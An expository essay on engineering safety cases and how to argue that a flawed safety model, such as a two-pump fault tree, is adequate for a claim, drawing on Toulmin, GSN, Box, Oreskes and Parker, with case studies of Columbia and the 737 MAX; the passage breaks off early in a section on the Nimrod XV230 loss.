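# Arguing that a flawed safety model is good enough: assumptions, justification and assessment

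## What is a safety model, and why does a safety case depend on one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A pump that is safe enough for a swimming pool may not be safe enough for a reactor. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices, and in some British industries a new system cannot be approved without one. Definitions vary a little between industries, but most specify the use and environment. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, also does this, and adds that the argument has to be "convincing and valid".

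Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to support its claims with arguments and evidence. *Safety cases*, the guide ONR's inspectors work from, defines claims as assertions about safety, arguments as the reasoning that links claims to evidence, and evidence as the supporting facts and information, such as test results, operating experience and engineering calculations. The organisation responsible for the site, which ONR calls the dutyholder, writes and owns the case.

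The practice of writing safety cases grew out of accidents. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Recommendations followed that operators should argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard worked out the conceptual basis in the 1990s. Regulators are still adjusting the practice. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR announced that one shorter guide would replace two older ones, after a government review had asked for simpler cases. It is still unclear whether safety cases make systems safer than other methods would. Habli and colleagues found little empirical work on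 the question, and they think good comparisons would be hard to run.

### Safety assessments and safety models

Safety assessment is the work of finding out whether a facility meets its safety requirements and, if not, what more it needs. ONR takes this definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards. The safety case is the argument that uses the results. In the usual British sense, an assessor reviews the safety case for either the operator or a regulator.

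Much of a safety assessment consists of building and running safety models. A safety model represents how a system can fail or cause harm, and engineers use it to draw conclusions about the system's safety. It may be a diagram, a table, a set of equations or a computer program.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a fault tree as starting from one undesired event and working back to the combinations of faults that could realistically cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst works in the opposite direction, listing the ways each component can fail and tracing how each failure affects the system. A simulation is a program that imitates the system's behaviour over time, so engineers can see, for instance, how quickly a plant overheats once its cooling stops.

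Practitioners disagree about where a safety model belongs in the documentation. Habli and colleagues ask whether hazard simulations are part of the safety case or an input to it. The safety argument depends on the simulation results in either case.

### Two pumps

As an illustration, suppose a plant needs cooling whenever it shuts down. It has two standby pumps, and either can cool the plant alone. Each pump's probability of failure on demand is 1 in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs the pump. The safety case must show that the whole cooling system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000.

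Nobody can show that by watching the plant. To be 95 per cent confident of the figure from trials alone, the operator would need about 30,000 demands without one failure of the whole system, which would take 3,000 years at ten demands a year. The figure for a single pump is easier to measure, because a manufacturer can start many pumps of the same type many times. So the engineers measure the parts and use a safety model to calculate the figure for the whole system.

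They draw a fault tree. At the top stands the undesired event, "no cooling on demand". Below it is an AND gate, a symbol meaning that the event above happens only if all the events beneath it happen. Beneath the gate are two events: pump A fails, and pump B fails. The chance of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has failed).

The engineers have no direct measurement of the second factor. They treat the two failures as independent, which means that the failure of A makes the failure of B no more likely, and so they put in B's ordinary figure:

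1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The result is a hundred times better than the target.

### The parts of an argument

An engineer who cites that number in a safety case is making an argument, and safety engineers mostly rely on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin objected to the old habit of sorting every argument into premises and a conclusion. He thought courts did better because they distinguish the functions of testimony, the interpretation of a statute and a plea for exemption.

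In Toulmin's best-known example, somebody asserts that Harry is a British subject. When a listener asks, "What have you got to go on?", the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin called the assertion the claim and the supporting fact the data. The listener may accept the fact and still ask, "How do you get there?" Another fact about Harry would not help, because the listener could ask the same question about it. The speaker has to give a general rule that permits the step from data to claim, namely that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Toulmin called such a rule the warrant.

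Verheij (2009) sets out the rest of the scheme in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. If the listener doubts the rule itself, the speaker points to the nationality laws, which are the backing. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the rule does not apply, such as Harry's parents being aliens or Harry having since become an American. Because such exceptions are possible, the speaker should say that Harry is "presumably" British, where "presumably" is the qualifier. Nearly all safety arguments are of this type. Hawkins describes them as mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it.

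Toulmin also noticed that people state their data explicitly but leave their warrants implicit. For example, a speaker cites the birth certificate without stating the rule. The same happens with fault trees, and a diagram of the argument makes it easier to see.

### The argument as a diagram

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing arguments. It originated at York in the early 1990s, and Toulmin's work strongly influenced it. Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal is a claim. A strategy describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. A solution refers to an item of evidence. A context gives a definition or sets the scope, a justification gives a reason for choosing a claim or strategy, and an assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement"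 on which the argument depends. Arrows join the elements. GSN is optional in British nuclear work, where ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any notation.

Here is the case for the two pumps in GSN terms, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Goal 1: The cooling system is acceptably safe for this plant.
  - Context: "Acceptably safe" means that cooling fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000.
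  - Strategy: Argue that one pump is enough, and that both pumps seldom fail together.
    - Goal 2: Either pump alone can cool the plant.
      - Solution: Results of a cooling test on each pump.
    - Goal 3: Both pumps fail together on no more than 1 demand in 10,000.
      - Solution: Fault tree for loss of cooling, result 1 in 1,000,000. **← This step relies on the tree.**

Toulmin's scheme fits GSN loosely. Bishop and colleagues match goals to claims, and relate strategies, smaller goals and solutions to warrants and grounds (another word for data). The table gives the nearest equivalents, and its last column applies them to the marked step.

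| Toulmin | Nearest GSN element | In the marked step |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Both pumps fail together on no more than 1 demand in 10,000 |
| Data | Solution | The fault tree's result, 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Warrant | Strategy, but only between one goal and another | If the tree gives a figure, one may take it that the real pumps do about as well |
| Backing | Justification | Reasons to trust this tree for these pumps |
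| Rebuttal | None in the core notation; an extension covers challenges | Unless a single cause stops both pumps |
| Qualifier | None; authors put it in the wording of the goal | "Presumably", or a stated level of confidence |

### How the tree's assumptions drop out of sight

The difficulty is in the warrant row. GSN allows a strategy between two goals, but not between a goal and a solution. Evidence connects directly to its goal by an arrow, which means that the evidence is sufficient to establish the goal. So where the case relies on the fault tree, the core notation has a box for the claim and a circle for the data, but only an arrow for the warrant. A careful author will attach an assumption or a justification to Goal 3, but the diagram is complete and valid GSN without either. SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

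The tree shows only that the plant loses its cooling on 1 demand in 1,000,000 if the two failures are independent, each pump fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and nothing except the pumps can stop the cooling. The safety case quotes the figure without the conditions, but Goal 3 still depends on all three, and so does the claim that the plant is safe. A reader who studies only the diagram won't see these conditions.

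The word "assumption" has two uses here, which makes it easier to miss that a safety model's assumptions may not appear in the safety argument. An assumption of the model is something it takes as true without deriving it. A GSN assumption element contains whatever the person writing the argument decided to put there. In SCSC's example, a strategy of eliminating all hazards carries the assumption that someone has identified all the credible ones. That assumption belongs to the argument and is stated in it. A fault tree's assumptions may be in an appendix to the reliability report or in the analyst's head, and they appear in the GSN diagram only if someone adds them.

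Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in *Safety Case Development* that safety analyses often left out the formulae or assumptions behind their calculations. Their evidence, from the 1990s, was their experience of the aerospace, car, nuclear and rail industries rather than a survey, and they added that the skill of safety engineers normally produced sound cases all the same. Their example of a missing assumption is that probabilities are small enough to allow shortcuts in the calculation. Suppose two pumps each fail independently on 1 demand in 1,000. The chance that at least one fails is 1/1,000 + 1/1,000, less the overlap of 1/1,000,000, and most people would drop the overlap because it barely changes the result. If the pumps age until each fails on 1 demand in 5, the shortcut gives 40 per cent when the right answer is 36 per cent. An engineer who inherits the number without the formula cannot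 tell that it depended on the pumps being reliable.

Wilson and colleagues also give an example that could apply to the two-pump case. The high-level argument is that a system with two parallel lanes is good enough "so long as the lanes fail independently". The supporting evidence is a reliability calculation and a separate analysis confirming that the lanes are independent. Because the argument states this condition, an assessor can see it and ask for the analysis. In the pump diagram above, the condition is only implicit in the multiplication.

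ONR's guide covers both halves of the problem, at least in principle. Under it, a case should state its assumptions and limitations, and the evidence can include both engineering calculations and code validation reports, which document checks on the computer programs behind the calculations. In Toulmin's terms, a calculation is data and a validation report is closer to backing. Bishop and colleagues similarly suggest that the backing for an engineering argument might be the validation of the scientific laws it uses. Calculating the fault tree to more decimal places would only add data, and the engineer would still have to justify the step from the result to the claim about the pumps.

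A safety model also limits what the case can claim. Bishop and colleagues point out that a claim can refer only to things that are present in the model at that level of detail. In the pump case, Goal 1 is about cooling and Goal 3 is about pumps, and the argument moves from one to the other because the fault tree has no other parts. Goal 2 covers some of the gap by showing that one working pump is enough, but it does not cover a valve left shut after maintenance. If that happens, both pumps run and the plant gets no water, yet the fault tree counts the demand as a success.

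## If every model is wrong, when is one good enough?

The fault tree for the two pumps has no valve, and adding one would not complete it, because the power supply, the water tank and the maintenance crew would still be missing. Since every model leaves something out, an engineer might prefer to show that the plant is safe by testing it rather than modelling it.

### How far testing goes

Suppose the cooling system fails on a proportion p of demands, and each demand is like another toss of the same loaded coin. The chance of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). The tester wants n to be so large that a system as bad as p would get through the trial with a chance of only α. Setting e^(−np) equal to α and solving for n gives

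n = ln(1/α)/p.

For 99 per cent confidence α is 0.01, and ln(100) is about 4.6. Showing that the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000 therefore takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and showing 1 in 1,000,000 takes 4.6 million. The 30,000 demands in the earlier calculation were for 95 per cent confidence. A single failure during the trial raises the number needed from 46,000 to about 66,000. By the same formula, thirty years without a failure at ten demands a year would let the operator claim, with 99 per cent confidence, only that the system fails no more than about 1 time in 65.

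Software engineers ran into an extreme form of this limit when some safety-critical computers had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the formula above, demonstrating this would take more than 500,000 years of failure-free running on one machine, or more than 500 years on a thousand machines side by side. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted their best-known paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In it they argued that such requirements are often at or beyond the state of the art, and that the harder part is usually demonstrating that a system meets them. Three years later Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still thought it impossible to demonstrate very high dependability soundly before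 the software went into operation.

For a single pump, about 4,600 failure-free starts support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per start, and a test rig can practically run that many. But those starts don't measure how often two pumps in one plant fail together, so the engineers still need the model. Modelling software as a set of separate parts has the same problem, because the engineer then has to show how the parts fail together, which again takes more testing than anyone can do.

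Testing also relies on a model, because the formula holds only if the demands are independent, the pumps do not age during the trial, and the trial resembles real use. For example, a pump that starts reliably in a clean workshop may not start in a flooded basement.

### Wrong but useful

The statistician George Box used "All models are wrong but some are useful" as a section heading in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979). He gave the example of the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form reflects a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought it pointless to ask whether such a model is true, and preferred to ask whether it is "illuminating and useful". He also thought that adding detail could never make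 a model true and that the process would never end, because a critic can always object that the errors might be skewed or correlated, or that somebody chose the wrong variables.

People often quote Box's heading as a reason not to worry about a model's errors, although most of his paper is about when a wrong model does harm. Box borrowed a result from the study of measurement error. For small errors, the error in an answer is roughly the error in an assumption multiplied by the rate at which the answer changes with that assumption. A small mistake in an assumption with a high rate can therefore do more harm than a large mistake in one with a low rate.

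Whether a model is good enough depends partly on which assumption is wrong. In the pump example (all figures illustrative), if each pump fails on 1 demand in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the tree's result rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 4 in 1,000,000, which is still 25 times better than the target of 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that the 1 in 1,000 figure is right, but pump B fails one time in five when pump A has failed, perhaps because both draw on the same power supply. The system then fails on 1 demand in 5,000 and misses the target. When one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

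Box was most worried about errors that mislead badly and that routine checks are unlikely to reveal. His example was Bartlett's test, a standard method for comparing the spread of several data sets. It assumes the data follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and departures too slight for ordinary checks to detect can ruin its results. Box advised building protection against such errors into the method from the start. He added that this requires statisticians "to worry about the right things", a talent he thought they had not always shown. Overlooking dependence between the pumps is an error of this kind, because the manufacturer can test thousands of pumps one at a time without seeing any sign of it.

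### The case against validation

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) took a harder line in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, arguing that no model of a natural system can be verified or validated. They were writing about computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which modellers routinely described in those terms. Some of these models supported the case for burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

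To verify a statement is to establish its truth, and they held that this is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently known to be correct. Their example was the promise "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the writer is out because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete. Models of the earth are incomplete in the same way, because their inputs come from patchy measurements that rest on further assumptions. A fault tree of a cooling system is also open in this sense, as the shut valve shows.

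Agreement with observation does not prove a model correct either, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out. The tree assumes that pumps A and B each fail independently on 1 demand in 1,000, so both fail on 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose each pump really fails on only 1 demand in 10,000, but B fails one time in 100 when A has failed. The tree's answer is then exactly right, although both its inputs are wrong by a factor of ten. If the pumps wear until each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and B still fails one time in 100 when A has failed, both will fail on 1 demand in 100,000, ten times as often as the tree predicts.

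Oreskes and colleagues accepted that observations can confirm a model, but only partly and by degrees. They were sceptical of calibration, in which a modeller adjusts the inputs until the output fits past data, because the model usually needs adjusting again when new data arrive. They also cited a review of five studies that had checked old groundwater predictions. None of the models had predicted accurately, in some cases because the modellers had misunderstood the system and in others because conditions had changed in ways they did not foresee. Five studies from one field cannot give a failure rate for models in general, but they show that a model can fit past data well and still forecast badly.

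Engineers have been more hopeful about checking programs. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argued that one can check with a high degree of confidence that a program solves its equations correctly, though they agreed that validating the mathematical model itself is the major bottleneck. Some of the disagreement is about words, because Oreskes and colleagues also wanted modellers to compare programs with known solutions and objected only to calling this verification.

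The position of Oreskes and colleagues is a problem for regulators because every fault tree fails the test of verification, however carefully it is built. They thought the main value of a model was heuristic, meaning that it helps researchers decide what to study next, but a regulator who has to approve or refuse a plant needs more than that. Where public safety is at stake, they did expect the modeller to show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence ends, but they didn't say how close is close enough.

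### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker starts from the same scepticism. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) points out that it makes little sense even to confirm a model as a whole, because its makers usually know from the outset that some of its assumptions are false. They can instead confirm or refute the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

Parker distinguishes two ways this hypothesis might be true. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose, and how likely they must be can depend on the stakes. Safety cases need the second, more demanding sense. An engineer may leave a shared power supply out of a fault tree and still reach a true conclusion because the supply happens to be very reliable, but an assessor who accepted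 that way of drawing fault trees would sooner or later approve an unsafe plant.

A model's purpose can also include a condition on how it reaches its result. Parker mentions the goal of predicting something correctly for roughly the right reasons. This condition seems sensible for a safety case, which has to give reasons.

In Parker's account, a model has to suit its target, its user, the method of use, the circumstances and the goal, all at once. Very accurate equations may be useless for explaining something if they are too complicated for the user to see the explanation in them. Parker's main real example is a model that Dutch researchers built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta. It had to predict floods and droughts well enough and run fast enough to explore many policies within a five-year programme. A more detailed model that took a month per run would have been worse for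 the job.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a shorter definition, as part of a formula for how doubt about an argument should change a risk estimate. They call a representation adequate if it can "predict the relevant system features at the required precision". Newton's mechanics is adequate for many calculations but not for the orbits of electrons. A climate model that gives only global temperatures may answer a broad question, but it is inadequate for predicting how future generations will fare, which depends on local temperature and rainfall.

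A model in a safety case is used to support a stated claim, so it is adequate if it gets the relevant features right, to the precision the claim requires, in the context where people will use it.

### One fault tree and three claims

The same two-pump tree can be adequate for one claim but not for another. The result depends on the chance that pump B fails when pump A has failed. The table shows how large that chance can be before each claim becomes false. The figures are illustrative.

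| Claim: both pumps fail together on no more than | When A has failed, B may fail | What the engineer has to show about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 1,000 | every time | Nothing |
| 1 demand in 10,000 | 1 time in 10 | B usually survives whatever stopped A |
| 1 demand in 1,000,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | A's failure makes B's no more likely |

The weakest claim would hold even if the independence assumption were completely false, because two pumps that always failed together would still fail on only 1 demand in 1,000. The claim the plant needs, 1 in 10,000, can still hold if some failures have shared causes. The strongest claim, which is the number at the top of the tree, holds only if none do.

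Whether a model is good enough depends on the context as well as the claim. Suppose the operator builds a second plant with the same pumps and runs both pumps from one electrical supply. The tree and the claim are unchanged, but whatever stops pump A may now stop pump B too. The pump figure may also not hold in a new setting. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that judging data by their purpose can break down when the people who produce the data are not the ones who use them. A plant engineer who takes 1 in 1,000 from a manufacturer's catalogue may not know what water the manufacturer used, or whether a pump that started on the second attempt counted as a failure.

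### Does any model pass?

One objection is that "adequate for purpose" excuses any model, since a modeller can choose a purpose to fit it. The Strategy Bridge's *Right, Wrong, & Relevant* complains that Box's slogan makes usefulness the only criterion but never defines it. One group working on Yucca Mountain suggested judging a model only by whether it was good enough for its job, which there meant showing that the site complied with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumed the regulations were adequate. They also discussed a hydrologist's suggestion that when a model cannot meet a performance criterion, one may have to replace the criterion with something more plausible, and asked, "Who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable?"

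Once the purpose is fixed, a model can fail this standard, even if it would pass for another purpose. Parker's example is a climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab, which can be ruled out for predicting changes in ocean currents without running it. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave less weight to some recent models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other quantities.

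The objection still applies when the purpose changes. Parker recommends that evaluators who cannot show that a model is adequate for one purpose consider an easier one that still interests them. That is reasonable in research, but in a safety case it works only if the easier claim is still strong enough for the plant. An engineer who discovers that the pumps share a power supply can fall back to the claim of 1 in 1,000, for which the tree will be adequate, but the safety case still fails because the plant needs 1 in 10,000. Setting the target before anyone sees what the model can support guards against weakening the claim to suit the model. Whether the target itself is right is a question for regulators and the public, and it cannot be settled by studying the model.

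### Can anyone know before the accident?

The other serious difficulty is that people may find out whether a model was adequate only after they have used it. Parker describes the direct check, which is to use the model many times as intended and count how often it succeeds. This works for a model that forecasts a wind farm's output, but nobody wants to check a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor this way. Checking the pump tree directly means watching the system itself, which takes the same 46,000 demands that made the engineers turn to a model. In general, an operator who could directly check the claim a safety model supports would hardly need the model.

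An evaluator can still use indirect evidence, such as how the model was built, how its components perform in tests, and how it performs in similar cases. All of these can mislead. In Parker's reactor example, scientists might test their model on other materials spreading over simple terrain, although the reactor stands among hills. Good results from a single component prove little if the whole model works only because errors in different components offset each other. There is also no settled way to combine the evidence. The Dutch researchers concluded that their model was adequate after answering yes to a list of questions, but Parker notes that they did not explain why those questions were enough. Parker's later handbook chapter, *Model Evaluation* (2024), again lists the obstacles, including scarce observations and models too opaque to inspect.

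Operating experience is more informative when it includes failures. If the tree is right, the chance that both pumps fail together at least once in 300 demands is about 3 in 10,000, so one such failure would be strong evidence against the tree. Thirty years without a failure would be much weaker evidence in its favour, because a system ten times worse than the target would have about a 74 per cent chance of the same record.

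Critics could conclude that the standard is too demanding to use. Parker replies that evaluators will sometimes remain uncertain whether a model is adequate for any purpose they care about, and that this is an unfortunate limit of their knowledge, not a fault in the standard. The reply seems right, but it leaves a problem for safety work, because before the plant runs, evaluators can only give reasons for judging a model adequate, and their judgement may be wrong.

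### Pessimistic models

Engineers often try to avoid the problem by deliberately modelling the plant as less safe than they expect it to be. Such a model does not have to be accurate, so long as all its errors overstate the risk. For the pumps, the analyst could assume that B fails one time in twenty when A has failed. The result is 1 in 20,000, which is half of what the target allows. The analyst then has to argue only that B survives at least nineteen times in twenty, which is much easier than arguing that the pumps are perfectly independent.

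But the pessimism covers only what is in the model. Suppose the maintenance crew leaves the shared valve shut on 1 demand in 5,000. The plant now loses its cooling on about 1 demand in 4,000, and using more pessimistic pump figures would not have revealed the valve error. Box's advice to build protection in from the start has the same limit, since the analyst has to think of the danger first. To call a model pessimistic, an engineer has to show which way each simplification errs and that nothing left out is large enough to use up the margin.

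Whether an error is cautious or optimistic can also depend on the hazard. Assuming that the pumps deliver only their minimum flow is cautious for overheating but optimistic for flooding, because if a pipe breaks, the pumps will pour out more water than the model allows for.

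## What has happened when a model's assumptions went unargued?

In January 2003, Boeing engineers used a model to judge how badly a piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia. They regarded the model as pessimistic, but that reputation came from tests on debris hundreds of times smaller. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Investigators also found gaps in the safety analysis behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Boeing had relied on an untested assumption about pilots, and the people behind the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

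### Columbia: a tool outside its range

A piece of foam came off Columbia's external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Boeing's analysts estimated that the piece measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches, and that it struck at about 750 feet per second. The Board judged these estimates remarkably accurate.

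To get from the estimates to the damage, the analysts used Crater, an equation for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

depth = 0.0195 × size × impact / resistance

The three terms are:

- size = L^0.45 × d^0.55
- impact = ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3)
- resistance = S^(1/4) × R^(1/6)

Here L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of its speed at right angles to the surface, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. S and R are the strength and density of the tile. The constant 0.0195 comes from measurements, not theory.

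This equation gives a result for debris of any size. For the cylinder that stood in for Columbia's foam, the size term is about eleven times as large as for the largest cylinder in the tests, so the predicted depth is also about eleven times as large if everything else is equal. Nobody had done an experiment to find out whether real tiles follow the same curve at that size.

| | Crater's tests | Columbia analysis |
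|---|---|---|
| Volume of debris | Up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 millilitres) | 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres) |
| Largest cylinder | 3/8 inch across, 3 inches long | 6 inches across, 20 inches long |
| Type of tile | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 |
| Target | Single tiles | Groups of tiles, as on the shuttle |

Engineers had not tested larger pieces of debris because they did not believe that any could hit the shuttle, and this set the limits of the model. The strike on Columbia disproved that belief. Analysts then used the model to assess the strike, even though it was outside those limits.

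Crater also had a reputation as a "conservative" tool, because it had predicted worse damage than the tests produced. The Board accepted that it overstated damage within its validated limits, but found that its precision outside them was unknown. Nextgov's *Board blasts shuttle analysis* (2003) reported that Crater predicted tile damage to Columbia's wing, and that the team assessing the debris discounted the result. A bad result is easier to discount when the tool is known to exaggerate, but the evidence that Crater exaggerated came from pieces of 3 cubic inches or less.

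The foam also hit a part of the wing that Crater does not cover. According to the Board's findings, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the hole was in panel 8 of the left wing's leading edge, where the panels are made of reinforced carbon-carbon rather than tile. Engineers had a similar equation for these panels, but they had built it to help designers choose panel thickness and had checked it in 1984 against ice cylinders less than an inch across.

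A model adequacy argument is an explicit argument that a safety model is adequate for the claim that relies on it. For Columbia, the argument would have had to be that the two equations do not understate the damage from up to 1,920 cubic inches of foam hitting this wing's tiles and panels at 750 feet per second. An engineer writing this argument would have found no test with debris anywhere near that size. Other computer codes could handle larger debris, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because of the time it would take to match their results to experiments. The remaining way to find out was to look at the wing, and NASA's engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit.

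NASA's managers declined to get the pictures for reasons that went well beyond Crater. The day after launch, before any analysis had started, they had already logged their belief that the strike posed no safety issue, citing the toughness of the panels, the speed and energy of the impact, and an earlier analysis in which the shuttle could return safely even if something had pierced a panel. The team studying the debris had no formal standing within the programme and no one directing it. Above all, the managers were trying to keep to a launch date of 19 February 2004 for part of the International Space Station, with no slack left in the schedule. The Board found that their concern about the foam was mostly about its effect on later flights.

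### The 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, it read about 59 degrees higher. On both flights MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

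To certify an aircraft, its makers carry out a functional hazard assessment, listing the ways each function can fail and grading the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines what the design, the procedures and the training have to achieve. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and took part in both inquiries. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing graded unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, and used four assumptions about pilots to do so:

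- Pilots will readily recognise the fault and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for instance by adjusting the stabiliser, which pilots call trimming.
- Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

These assumptions have numbers behind them. A team from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, examined them in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). FAA guidance often allows a pilot 1 second to recognise a fault and 3 seconds to react. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in 4 seconds it moves

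0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot should be able to overcome. On the Lion Air flight the first unintended movement lasted 10 seconds. At the same rate that is 2.7 degrees, two and a half times as much.

The recorded justification for the assumptions was that they agreed with FAA guidance, which they did. In Toulmin's terms, the guidance was the backing for the step from "MCAS misfires" to "the pilots will cope". The review team looked for studies to support the recognition and reaction times and found none. The 3-second figure dated back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It was also an instruction to test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less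 than 1 second, so they did not have to defend the usual figure.

Boeing tested how pilots responded in an engineering simulator when the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. But the simulation did not include the faulty sensor that would cause such a movement in service. In the real aircraft, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts on pilots. The safety assessment needed evidence of how pilots respond to several problems at once, and the simulator tests covered only one.

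One assumption also removed a hazard from the analysis. If the pilots trim after an unintended movement but the sensor still reads high, MCAS starts again after 5 seconds. Boeing concluded repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to trim each time. The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 activations over the last 6 minutes. They countered each one, but not fully in the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

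The safety analysis contains another borrowed number. For some flight conditions, Boeing had to show that a "hazardous" MCAS failure had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It used a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system itself had to meet only 1 in 10,000. As in the two-pump tree, multiplying the figures works only if the two events are unrelated. The review team objected that the 1 in 1,000 came from a method for choosing flight tests, which in the team's view was never meant for calculations of this kind.

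To argue explicitly that its model was adequate, Boeing would have had to claim that ordinary airline pilots, not expecting a fault and with several alerts going off, would recognise unintended nose-down trim and fully correct it within about 4 seconds, however often it recurred. Somebody could have tested that claim before the aircraft entered service by failing the sensor in a simulator with airline crews. Hoping that crews would recover was not foolish, since on the flight before the Lion Air crash another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim after several activations, and landed safely. But that crew had not responded as Boeing assumed either, and one recovery in three flights does not justify relying on the next crew to recover.

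The Ethiopian crew had more guidance than the Lion Air crew, because after the first crash the FAA had ordered new instructions that described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The flight data suggest that the crew switched it off while the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the impact, the electric trim appears to have been on again, and MCAS moved the stabiliser once more. These accounts come from preliminary reports, and the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed what the pilots did.

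Much else went wrong with the aircraft. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. The review team found no feature in MCAS to limit the effects of a fault, such as comparing the sensors, and noted that Boeing's own instructions for safe design ranked such features ahead of reliance on pilots. If so, even a sound argument about pilots' reaction times would have supported only the second-best solution. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual, so pilots were unlikely to know that it existed. The FAA had handed much of the approval work to Boeing, where about 1,500 people did it, supervised by an FAA office of 45. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has sections on conflicts of interest in that arrangement and on "a plan to downplay MCAS".

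### Nimrod: a conclusion assumed at the start

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230 during a mission over Helmand, killing all 14 people on board. The British government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger beforehand. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the fire a pure technical failure and said the pipe had been exposed.

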